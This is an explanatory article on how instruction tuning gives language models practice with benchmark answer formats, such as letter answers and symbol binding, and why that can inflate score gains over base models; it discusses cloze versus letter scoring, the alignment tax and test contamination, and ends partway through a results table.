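# Answer-format familiarity from instruction tuning as a source of inflated benchmark scores

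## How base and tuned models are tested

Answer-format familiarity is a language model's practice at giving answers in the form a test accepts, such as a letter from A to D or a number after a fixed phrase. Instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, provides much of that practice. A model can therefore score higher on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) after tuning than before, without having learned any new facts.

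### From base model to tuned model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts each next token well across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. After an exam question, it may produce the answer or another exam question, since many web pages list questions one after another.

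The next stage is instruction tuning, which is supervised training on pairs of instructions and desired responses. Preference training usually follows, using judgements that one response is better than another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied both stages to OpenAI's GPT-3. They first fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good responses. Contractors then ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs with a high predicted reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion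 parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. The small model is unlikely to have held more knowledge than the large one, but tuning had changed how it responded.

Current pipelines have more stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one in full for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining uses 5.9 trillion tokens, a "midtraining" stage adds 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text and practice problems, and a third stage trains the model to handle long documents. Supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow, with some of the rewards in reinforcement learning coming from programs that check whether an answer is right. The midtraining data include instructions by design, so even the base model has seen some before tuning starts.

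A "base model" is usually one that has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, but some papers use the term for instruction-tuned models. *Safety Tax* (2025) uses it for Qwen-32B-instruct, and *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) takes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its base.

### MMLU and GSM8K

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the best-known test with lettered answers. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled 15,908 four-option questions, many from freely available practice exams, in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Random guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the team estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, while the three smaller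 versions scored within about one percentage point of chance.

A score of 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, does not show whether a model knows nothing about the subjects or knows a fair amount but cannot turn that knowledge into a letter.

GSM8K problems require a number as the answer instead of a choice among options, so guessing scores near zero. The dataset has 8,500 school word problems, of which *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) sets aside 1,000 for testing. Solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, a farmer milks her cows three times, gets 68, 82 and then 50 gallons, and sells all but 24 gallons at $3.50 a gallon. The solver has to find her revenue, which is $616. Only the final number is marked, so a solution that reaches 616 through faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

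The form of a response can affect how many GSM8K problems a model solves, regardless of how the answers are marked. In experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when fine-tuned to write out its solutions, but 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the final answer directly. Writing out the steps helps the model reach the right number, so a higher score after a change in answer style can reflect a real gain in problem solving.

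### One question, scored in three ways

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, uses a school science question about which material makes up most of the Earth's core. The options are A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma and D. quartz.

Under letter scoring, the prompt contains the question, the four labelled options and the word "Answer:". The model writes no answer; the tester reads the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as its choice. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 this way. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, does the same in the version of MMLU described in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024).

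Under cloze scoring the options disappear from the prompt. The tester appends each option's text to the question in turn and computes how probable the model finds it there. Long texts are at a disadvantage, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so testers usually correct for length. For MMLU, Gu and colleagues divide by the number of characters:

score(a) = ln P(a | question) / number of characters in a

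Tests whose options contain unusual phrases are scored with a different correction, ln [P(a | question) / P(a | "Answer:")], which measures how much the question raises an option's probability over its probability without the question. This reduces the penalty on a rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" when it is compared with a common word such as "bathtub".

Here is how the two methods might treat one base model. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

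| Option | Probability of the letter | ln P of the option's text | Characters, with leading space | ln P per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | 0.34 | −6.3 | 7 | −0.90 |
| B. iron | 0.27 | −2.0 | 5 | −0.40 |
| C. magma | 0.22 | −4.2 | 6 | −0.70 |
| D. quartz | 0.12 | −7.0 | 7 | −1.00 |

The model comfortably picks iron when scored by cloze, but when scored by letter it picks A, which is wrong. It associates the Earth's core with iron, but it only weakly links the letter B to iron in this prompt, so a mild preference for the letter A determines its answer. Letter preferences can also be large. When Alzahrani and colleagues moved the correct option to position A in every MMLU question, the score of Llama2-7B's base model rose from 41.8% to 66.4%. When the correct option was always at D, the score fell to 23.4%, which is below chance.

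In the third method, the model writes out a response, and a grader, which may be a simple program or another model, extracts the final answer and marks it. If the same model writes only that the core consists mostly of iron, a human examiner would accept the answer, but a program that searches for a letter would find none and record a failure. If the model writes "B" and then continues with a new question of its own and the answer "C", a program that takes the last letter would mark "C" instead of "B".

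*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models on six MMLU subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model beat guessing only when it was scored on the text of the options rather than their labels. The paper also tested three model sizes on an artificial multiple-choice task that needs no facts and just requires picking the option that contains a given token. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did better than chance. This second result is stronger evidence of difficulty with the format, because ignorance of the subject matter cannot explain it.

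Strong models score higher by letter than by cloze. Gu and colleagues found that Llama3-70B's base model scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by cloze on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In cloze scoring, the model never sees the options, so it spreads its probability over every reasonable wording of the answer, and an option like "none of the above" cannot be scored properly. Under Gu and colleagues' standard, testers therefore run both methods and keep the better score. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend a hybrid, in which the prompt shows all the options but the tester scores their text. This reduced models' preference for options in particular positions on both benchmarks they tried, though accuracy was generally lower than under letter scoring.

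### Examples, templates and unequal settings

A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples before the question, and MMLU provides five fixed examples per subject. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU with examples and about 37.7% without them.

Five solved questions on a subject such as microeconomics can teach a model little about the subject, but they do show that the expected answer is one capital letter. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the usual examples with trivial ones, such as choosing the capital of France from four cities, and found that scores changed only slightly. This fits the idea that the examples mostly convey the form of the task, although the experiment was about the stability of rankings and did not test that idea in isolation.

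The chat template further complicates testing tuned models. During tuning, developers wrap every instruction and response in fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model learns to respond after one marker and to stop by producing another. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used an early version, with plain-text labels for the two speakers, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They left completely unprompted models out of their human comparisons because they expected such models to be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or signal the end of a response.

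Testers have decent reasons to treat the two kinds of model differently. A base model typically gets plain text with solved examples, and the tester reads its probabilities. A tuned model typically gets its chat template, often without examples, and writes out an answer for a grader. This setup is closer to how people will use the tuned model. Gu and colleagues wrote their standard for base models only, and left for later how to extract answers from written text and how to divide a prompt into chat messages. Ettinger and colleagues keep separate test suites for base and tuned models.

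Each arrangement makes sense on its own, but subtracting one score from the other causes problems, as it did in the first MMLU results. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 by the probability it gave each answer letter, but they scored UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, by matching the words it wrote to the words of the options. UnifiedQA scored 48.9% and beat the largest GPT-3, and they concluded that fine-tuning helps. However, difficulty answering with letters would have lowered only GPT-3's score.

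The MMLU scores in *Olmo 3* alone also do not separate better reasoning from better delivery of the answer. Ettinger and colleagues report the 32-billion-parameter base model's scores in four groups of subjects, with an unweighted average of about 77%. The Olmo 3.1 Think model, built on that base, scores 86.4%. In the previous generation, the base model averaged about 76% by the same rough calculation, and the instruct model scored 77.1%. Tuning seems to have added about nine points in the newer generation and one in the older. The Think model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which probably explains much of the difference.

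### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when it is trained to be more helpful, honest or harmless. For instance, a model might solve fewer mathematics problems after safety training than before it.

Nobody can observe capability directly, so researchers measure the effect of tuning as a whole by comparing the benchmark scores of the tuned model and its base model. The two share an architecture and pretraining, so any difference in what they can do must come from the later training. The benchmarks already exist and take few resources to run. Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" when their models, after RLHF, scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tracks this drop in scores during RLHF on a model with 3 billion parameters and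 finds that it grows as the reward rises.

Comparing scores before and after tuning is reliable only if the score reflects capability equally well both times. If it doesn't, format learning can bias the estimate. In an early example, Askell and colleagues used a word-prediction test called Lambada to measure how much accuracy their models lost when given a long prompt that made them behave as polite assistants. The prompt lowered accuracy slightly, but details of the test's formatting affected scores much more.

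*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes "alignment bonuses" in models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, which after RLHF scored higher than before on zero-shot tests and the same as before on few-shot tests. If RLHF had given the models new knowledge, at least some of the gain would probably have remained when solved examples preceded the question. The gain disappeared, as one would expect if RLHF had mainly taught the models what form of answer to give when there are no examples, because the examples would give the untuned models the same help. But RLHF may also have made the models better at working out what a question asks, and examples can help with that too. The result therefore doesn't establish how much of the zero-shot gain came from new capability and how much from practice with the answer format.

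## Format competence, knowledge and leaked test questions

Format competence is the ability to give an answer one already has, right or wrong, in the form the test accepts. If a model's answer to the question about the Earth's core is magma and it responds "C", the option for magma, it has shown format competence even though it gets no mark.

Format competence is specific to each answer format, so it is narrower than the general ability to follow instructions. *KCIF* (2024) found that models scored significantly lower when they had to print the text of the correct option instead of its label, although the instruction is hardly more difficult to understand. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 tuned models and accepted a response only if it exactly matched the correct label. The models averaged 42% with the labels A to D and 63% with the labels 1 to 4. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-3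 model scored 0% with letters and 64% with numbers. Phi-3 had the same knowledge in both cases, and random letters would have scored about 25%, so it must almost never have responded with a bare letter.

Researchers cannot directly observe which answers a model has, so they infer them with a less demanding test. Erkan's *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* measures knowledge and format separately. Knowledge accuracy is whether the model gives the correct answer in any form. For multiple-choice questions, the tester ranks the options by the probability the model assigns them, and for open questions a second language model checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response. Format-following accuracy is whether the response has the expected form, even if the answer is wrong. If the correct answer is Berlin and the test requires "#### Berlin", a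 model that writes "It is Berlin" gets credit for knowledge but not for format.

Format-following accuracy measures only part of format competence. A model that responded "A" to every question would follow the format perfectly, but its letters would be unrelated to its answers. A model also needs symbol binding, the ability to link an option's content to its label. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) introduced the term in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* and found that the ability varies greatly between models. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) isolates it with questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by the options A. yellow, B. grey, C. blue and D. pink. The model needs no prior knowledge to choose yellow, but it must still link that answer to the label A.

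Models seem to choose an option and find its letter in separate steps. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to predict which option Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B would choose. They then shuffled the labels, left the option texts in their original order, and ran the same probes again. Just after the last option, the probes could predict the text of the chosen option but not its new letter. They could predict the letter only close to the point where the model answers. A model can therefore give a wrong letter because it chose the wrong option or because it matched the right option to the wrong letter, and the score is the same in both cases.

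### New knowledge and knowledge the base model did not show

When a tuned model outscores its base model, tuning may have taught it something, or the base model may already have had the knowledge but not shown it. Testers can check for the second possibility by posing the questions to the base model in another format. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama-3.1 solved 91.5% and 90.0% of abstract-pattern problems in an open-ended format, but 62.5% and 68.5% in a multiple-choice format. With a gap this large, the multiple-choice score is a poor guide to what these models could do.

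A model's knowledge can stay hidden because the model lacks format competence, but also because the prompt doesn't elicit the fact. *Learning How to Ask* (2021) replaced hand-written prompts with trained vectors, extracted more facts from the same models, and concluded that language models "know more than we realized". *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) disputed this kind of inference, finding that better-scoring prompts often just push a model towards the most common answers in the test. For example, a prompt that made "London" a more likely answer would score well on a birthplace test full of people born in London, even if the model retrieved nothing about them. A better score with a new prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model already contained the knowledge.

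Tuning can also make knowledge harder to elicit. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models for the areas of 100 places, sampled 8 to 12 answers per question, and accepted any number within 5% of the true one. The most frequent answer from the base version of Gemma-3-27B was correct for 88% of the places, and at least one answer was correct for 95%. The seven-point difference is knowledge that the model had but did not reliably produce. Format is unlikely to explain that difference, since the task only required a number. The tuned version got 59% right in its chat format and 58% with the base model's prompt, and it gave at least one correct answer for 69% of the places.

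Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model forgot facts. That is a bit too strong, since a fact missing from a dozen samples may still be stored and come up rarely. They also chose each model's best wording using the same 100 places they scored. But poor format competence cannot easily explain the result, because the tuned model did about equally badly in the format it was tuned for. The gap was 35 points for Gemma-3-12B but only 8 for Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Nemo, so its size seems to depend on how each developer tuned the model.

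### Leaked questions and questions from other exams

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data. It raises a score because the model has memorized particular questions, whereas format competence helps with any question in the same form, including questions written after training ended.

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, deliberately contaminated models to test ways of detecting leaked questions. For each model, they picked 600 questions it had answered wrongly and trained it on 300 of them. In one method, they showed the model only the last seven words of a question and checked whether it could still choose the right option. In a more accurate method, they checked whether the model could reproduce the options' text. This method scored above 81% on F1, a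 measure that penalises both missed leaks and false alarms. These methods test for traces of individual questions, so they would not detect a model that had only had a lot of practice answering with option letters.

A model trained on thousands of questions from other exams is harder to classify. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, fine-tuned models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU. If none of these questions appears in MMLU, there is no contamination, but the model still gets practice in answering with letters. It may also learn facts, because a biology question in one exam can teach something needed to answer a different question in MMLU.

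Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for both learning relevant facts and practicing the answer format. Cloze scoring, which doesn't show the model the answer options, can help separate the two, because new facts should still raise the score while practice with answer letters should not. When they compared newer and older base models this way, the newer models' lead on MMLU almost disappeared, which suggests that most of it came from practice with the task.

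### Reasoning first and stopping on time

Teaching a model to reason before it answers changes the form of its responses, but the gain in scores mostly does not come from format competence. Cobbe and colleagues' model solved about four times as many GSM8K problems when it wrote out its solutions, and on most of the extra problems it probably had no correct answer to give until it had worked through the steps. If the base model would reason just as well after seeing a few worked examples, it already had the ability but did not show it, and tuning only made it reason by default.

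A tester could isolate the effect of format by giving both models the same worked solution without its last line and asking each to finish it. Any remaining difference in their scores would come mainly from how they state the answer.

Stopping after the answer is much closer to pure format competence. Erkan gives a GSM8K problem in which Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. A base model correctly works out that Leigh has 16, but then repeats the question, answers 8, and starts another explanation. The scorer checks for "#### 16" and records a failure. A model that learns to print the marker and stop will be scored correct without getting better at arithmetic.

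A model that writes both 16 and 8 may not have a settled answer. Erkan's definition of knowledge accuracy would still count the response as correct because it contains 16. This rule makes it easier for models that write many numbers to be marked correct. Counting only the first completed answer would be stricter, but it would give the same result here.

### Two simple models of a score

The two formulas below are illustrations of how format competence affects a score, and all the figures in them are invented. For written answers,

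score = valid-answer rate × accuracy among valid answers

The valid-answer rate is the share of responses that the scorer can read, and some scorers are strict. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) gave models medical exam questions, told them to return one letter and nothing else, and treated any deviation as a failure to follow instructions. Suppose a base model gives valid answers to 60% of questions and gets 70% of those right. Its score is 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%. If tuning raises the valid-answer rate to 98% and accuracy on valid answers stays at 70%, the score rises to 68.6%.

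The formula is true by definition if unreadable responses score zero. The assumption that accuracy among valid answers stays the same as more answers become valid fails if the answers that were valid before tuning came mostly from easy questions. For example, a model might know the answers to 90% of the 50 easy questions on a test and 40% of the 50 hard ones. Before tuning, it gives valid answers to 45 easy and 15 hard questions and gets 46.5 right on average, or 77.5% of its valid answers. After tuning, all its answers are valid and it gets 65 right on average. Someone who expected accuracy to stay at 77.5% would conclude that the model had lost 12.5 points of knowledge through tuning, even though its knowledge hadn't changed.

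Under letter scoring, the tester reads only the probabilities of the four letters, so every answer is valid and the first formula is no help. The second formula describes symbol binding instead:

S = kb + (1 − kb)/4

Here k is the share of questions the model can answer, and b is the share of those for which it links the answer to the right letter. The model therefore gets a share kb of all questions right through knowledge. It guesses on the rest, including those it can answer but cannot link to the right letter, and one guess in four is correct.

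If k stays at 0.60 while tuning raises b from 0.30 to 0.95, kb rises from 0.18 to 0.57. S then rises from 0.18 + 0.82/4 = 38.5% to 0.57 + 0.43/4 = 67.75%, a gain of 29.25 points with no change in the model's knowledge.

The same two scores could also come from a model that binds letters perfectly and has learned a great deal:

| k, share it can answer | b, share linked to the right letter | kb | S |
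|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 38.5% |
| 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 38.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 67.75% |
| 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 67.75% |

The MMLU score depends only on the product of k and b. Measuring it more precisely would not show whether a rise came from knowledge or from binding, so testers need a second kind of measurement.

The formula also makes several assumptions that don't hold for real models. Tuning may raise or lower k, and Khalil and Mourad's results suggest that tuning sometimes lowers it. The value of b may depend on the type of question. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found that letter scoring gave much lower results than cloze scoring on tasks that involve continuing natural text, and that solved examples in the prompt reduced the gap without closing it.

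Models' guesses are not random. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, found that models still favoured some options over others after supervised tuning, and attributed this mainly to weak symbol binding. A model that picks A whenever it is unsure will still guess right a quarter of the time if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. That rate no longer holds when they are spread unevenly, as when Alzahrani and colleagues moved every correct answer to the same position.

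Partial knowledge is a bigger problem for the formula. A model may be able to rule out two options without knowing the answer, and *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can also exploit patterns in the option set. Suppose a model cannot answer 40% of the questions, and its guesses on those would be right 40% of the time if it could link options to letters and 25% of the time if it could not. Raising b from 0.30 to 0.95 then lifts the score from 40.3% to 73.45%, a gain of about 33 points. The simple formula understates the effect of format here because binding also helps the model use its partial knowledge.

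### Is the gain inflation?

The argument that the gain in the worked example is inflation can be set out in four steps:

1. People use the MMLU score to measure how much a model knows about the test's subjects.
2. A gain in a score is inflated to the extent that it exceeds the gain in what people use the score to measure.
3. Tuning raised the score by 29.25 points by improving symbol binding, and the model's knowledge stayed the same.
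4. Therefore, the whole gain is inflation.

The second premise has a long history in research on school testing. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher, applies it to coaching, such as teaching pupils to eliminate options in a multiple-choice exam. Tes, a British education magazine, reports his view that coaching inflates scores if pupils would do worse with the test-specific details changed. He told Education Week in 2008 that scores can be inflated only if something about the test is predictable, which can be its format or scoring as well as its content. MMLU's format is very predictable, since its questions almost always have four options and a letter for an answer.

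Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, calls it a fallacy that high-stakes tests lead to teaching to the test and so to artificial gains. His argument is about what causes gains in schools, so a critic could accept it and still think that a gain from practice in answering with letters alone would be inflated.

The third premise is true by assumption in the example, but for a real model it needs evidence, and sometimes the evidence is against it. *ListQA* (2026) tested three pairs of base and tuned models on factual questions that require a list as the answer. The prompts included solved examples only for the base models. Tuning substantially improved the content of the answers in all three pairs but improved their format only marginally. Format competence therefore cannot account for most of the gain in content, though the result doesn't show whether tuning added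 knowledge or only improved the use of existing knowledge.

Even if all the premises hold, only the gain is inflated, not the tuned model's score. Correcting for guesses with the formula (4S − 1)/3 gives an estimate of how much each model knows: 18% for the base model and 57% for the tuned one, compared with a true figure of 60% for both. So the tuned model's score is nearly right and the base model's is much too low. Contamination is worse in this respect, because memorised answers can raise the tuned model's own score above what it would get on new questions.

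The main reply to the argument is that answering in a requested form is a real and useful skill. People who use models in software need responses that a program can read, so a model that knows the answer but cannot give it in that form may be useless to them. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of regional knowledge, requires models to put a letter inside an answer tag. It acknowledges that this may mix up knowledge with instruction following, but calls instruction following "a minimal requirement for modern LLMs". *The Atomic Instruction Gap* defends its strict scoring similarly.

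This reply rejects the first premise. If people use the score to measure how well a model performs when it has to answer in a fixed form, better symbol binding is part of what they want to measure, and the gain is genuine. But the reply holds only if the skill is reasonably general. *KCIF* and *The Atomic Instruction Gap* found that performance dropped after small changes in the required answer, which suggests that some tuned models have learned particular forms much better than others. A gain that disappears when the labels change from letters to numbers would be of little use to someone building software, so the score would be inflated as a measure of practical skill too.

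Whether a gain counts as inflation therefore depends on what the score is used for. Someone choosing a model to fill in medical codes should count the whole gain if the model handles the required form well. Someone measuring whether tuning increased or reduced the model's medical knowledge should exclude it. Neither judgment implies that the developer cheated. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is not malpractice, and compare it to runners' altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. They still think it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it.

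Benchmark developers could make the choice easier by stating what their scores are for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that about 21% required structured outputs, which can be difficult for models to produce. It recommends testing format skills separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting failure does not count as a failure at the task. It describes GSM8K as a test of "multi-step mathematical reasoning" scored by exact match. If GSM8K is meant to test reasoning, the base model that worked out that Leigh had 16 seashells and then kept writing should have received the mark.

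## How a model learns to answer with a letter

To answer the question about the Earth's core with a letter, a model has to read the labelled options, pick iron, find its label, and give the token "B" a higher probability than the other three letters. Almost any text gives a model practice at telling likely statements from unlikely ones, but far less text requires it to look up a label and respond with only that label. A model can therefore be decent at picking the right answer long before it can respond with the right letter.

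### Symbol binding and the order of the options

Robinson and colleagues test for symbol binding by changing the order of the options. In one example, GPT-3 chose A when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans. When they reversed the list, GPT-3 still chose A, which now meant French beans.

To measure this, they give a model each question with its options in every possible order, which is 24 orders for four options. The score is the share of orders in which the model picks its most common choice. A model that always picks the same option gets 100%, even if the option is wrong. A model that always responds "A" gets 25%, because each option sits at A in 6 of the 24 orders.

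On 100 school science questions, GPT-3 was about half as consistent as two models OpenAI had made from it: the largest InstructGPT, tuned to follow instructions, and Codex, fine-tuned on computer code. A smaller InstructGPT model stayed close to 25%, so tuning does not seem to be enough for a small model. Solved examples in the prompt made all the models more consistent.

The team then scored the three large models by letter and by cloze, with five solved examples in each prompt. The table gives the best score from three cloze variants, which differ in how they correct for length and rare phrases.

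| Test | Scoring | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | Cloze | 57.4% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| | Letter | 41.4% | 77.4% | 83.0% |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | Cloze | 57.2% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| | Letter | 50.2% | 89.6% | 89.2% |

On OpenBookQA, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by 36 points when scored by letter but by one point when scored by cloze. A tester who used only letter scoring would have concluded that tuning had nearly doubled the model's knowledge of school science. New knowledge is even harder to credit for the Codex result, since OpenAI fine-tuned Codex only on Python files, which contain little school science. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code teaches symbol binding because programs constantly refer to items by name or list position.

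Some of the 36 points come from something other than binding itself. A model that can use labels can also compare the options, which it doesn't see under cloze scoring. On RACE-m, the cloze score also rose by almost ten points, so tuning probably improved something besides the use of letters on that benchmark.

### Where the network settles on a letter

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for the layers that determine which letter the model gives.

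They used activation patching. First, they ran a question with the correct option at A and recorded only the model's answer. They ran it again with the correct option at B and saved each layer's output at the last token of the prompt. Then they repeated the first run, but replaced one layer's output with the one saved from the second run. If the model switches from A to B, the substituted output must carry the choice of letter.

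In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the switch happened at layer 24, and the effect came mainly from a single attention head. Layer 24 played the same role in the color-copying task and in HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage, although the model was much better at copying colors. This suggests that the model uses one mechanism to produce letters, whatever the question is about. If so, training that improves the mechanism on one test should help on others.

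The letter only becomes the model's most probable next token a few layers later. Between one and four of the 32 attention heads in a layer noticeably affect the letters, and they raise the chosen letter above the others. The feed-forward parts raise all four letters by about the same amount.

Unfamiliar labels slow this process down. When the team labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo model and a small Qwen model first put some probability on A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. They switched to the labels in the prompt abruptly, at layer 29 of 32 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. When the labels were 1 to 4, Olmo didn't go through the usual letters first. A model that relies on those letters this much may well lose points when a tester changes them, even if it understands the question just as well.

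With three solved examples in the prompt, Olmo 7B Instruct put nearly all its probability on the chosen letter. Without examples, it spread much of the probability over other tokens, but its accuracy was similar when the team compared only the four letters. This suggests that the examples mostly affected whether the model would write a letter, and had little effect on which letter it preferred. Letter scoring doesn't measure this difference, but grading the model's written answers would.

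Patching at the last token can't reveal a choice that the model made earlier in the prompt. Wong and colleagues therefore trained probes on the line break after each option, and the probes could often predict whether the model would choose that option. Probes trained on school science questions also separated right from wrong options perfectly on a color-copying task, in the middle and late layers of both models. A model therefore seems to evaluate each option as it reads it, before it picks one and looks up the label. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* had already described heads in Chinchilla that do something like this lookup by attending from the end of the prompt to the correct option's letter. The evidence for the whole sequence comes from two fairly small models and easy questions, so larger models may work differently on hard ones.

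### When the skill appears in pretraining

A base model can learn to answer with letters without any instruction tuning. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424, an open model released in 2024, at many points during its pretraining. Its letter score on MMLU stayed near chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its cloze score was already above chance and rising during this period, so the model was learning something about the subjects that the letter score did not reflect. The letter score then climbed past the cloze score, which levelled off. The finished base model scored 54.4% by letter.

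Wiegreffe and colleagues found an even sharper change in a later version of the same model. On the color-copying task, which requires no knowledge beyond the prompt, accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. Some checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that did well on colors still did badly on harder tests, as one would expect if using letters is a separate skill from knowing the answers. The model's preference for the right letter was weak at first and grew with further training, so a slight bias towards one letter could have changed many of its early answers.

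This kind of jump can also distort comparisons between two base models. The Allen Institute for AI announced OLMo-7B-0424 under the title "A 24 point improvement on MMLU", presumably over its previous 7-billion-parameter model. Gu and colleagues use the format in which each model scores better, and report 40.5% for the previous model by cloze and 54.4% for the new one by letter, a difference of about 14 points. The other ten points probably come from the previous model's difficulty with answering by letter. The 14-point difference is not a clean measure of knowledge either, because it compares scores from two formats.

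How much instruction tuning can add to a letter score therefore depends on the base model. A model whose pretraining ended before the jump can gain a lot by learning the format. If a model already matches letters to answer options well, as Llama3-70B does, a large gain after tuning would need another explanation.

### Why cloze scoring understates strong models

Cloze scoring avoids these problems with letters and works for weak models, but it bunches the scores of strong models together well below their real ability. On ARC-Challenge with 25 examples in the prompt, published cloze scores are 59.4% for Llama2-13B and 60.2% for Llama3-8B. By letter, the same two models score 67.6% and 78.6%.

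The main reason is that the most probable text isn't always the correct answer. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a question about which quotation comes from *Macbeth*. A line of Shakespeare is improbable English, so a model may score it lower than a plainer sentence, even if it can identify the play's lines. Common synonyms can also lower the correct option's score. If that option is "disheartened", a model may put most of its probability on "disappointed", which isn't among the options, and leave "disheartened" with less than a wrong but common word such as "bored". This is called surface form competition. Correcting scores for length doesn't reduce it, and correcting for a phrase's rarity reduces it only partly.

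Hiding the options also limits strong models' scores on questions that ask for a comparison, such as "Which of the following best describes a renewable energy source?" Stronger models may be better at comparing options, but they can't use that ability when the options are hidden, so cloze scores on these questions stop rising as models improve.

A low cloze score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Cloze scores are more useful for following one model over time, or for comparing models that are all too weak to answer with letters.

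### Teaching the format before the test

Another approach is to teach every model the letter format before scoring it by letter. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) tried this in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, using ten checkpoints of OLMo-1B spaced evenly over a pretraining run of one trillion tokens. They fine-tuned each checkpoint to output only the correct letter, training for 1,000 steps on 32,000 instances, half from SciQ, a science test, and half from SWAG, a test of commonsense continuations. They then tested the checkpoints on other benchmarks.

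The table shows results for the last checkpoint. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, CommonsenseQA and PIQA test everyday knowledge, and the last two rows are versions of the color-copying task.

| Test | Chance | Letter, no examples | Letter, 3 examples | Cloze | Letter, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.4% | 46.1% | 57.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 33.9% | 49.0% |
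| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 24.6% | 23.8% | 39.8% | 51.0% |
| PIQA | 50.0% | 51.6% | 46.9% | 73.4% | 62.4% |
| Colors, 4 options | 25.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Colors, 10 options | 10.0% | 9.0% | 12.0% | 97.0% | 85.0% |

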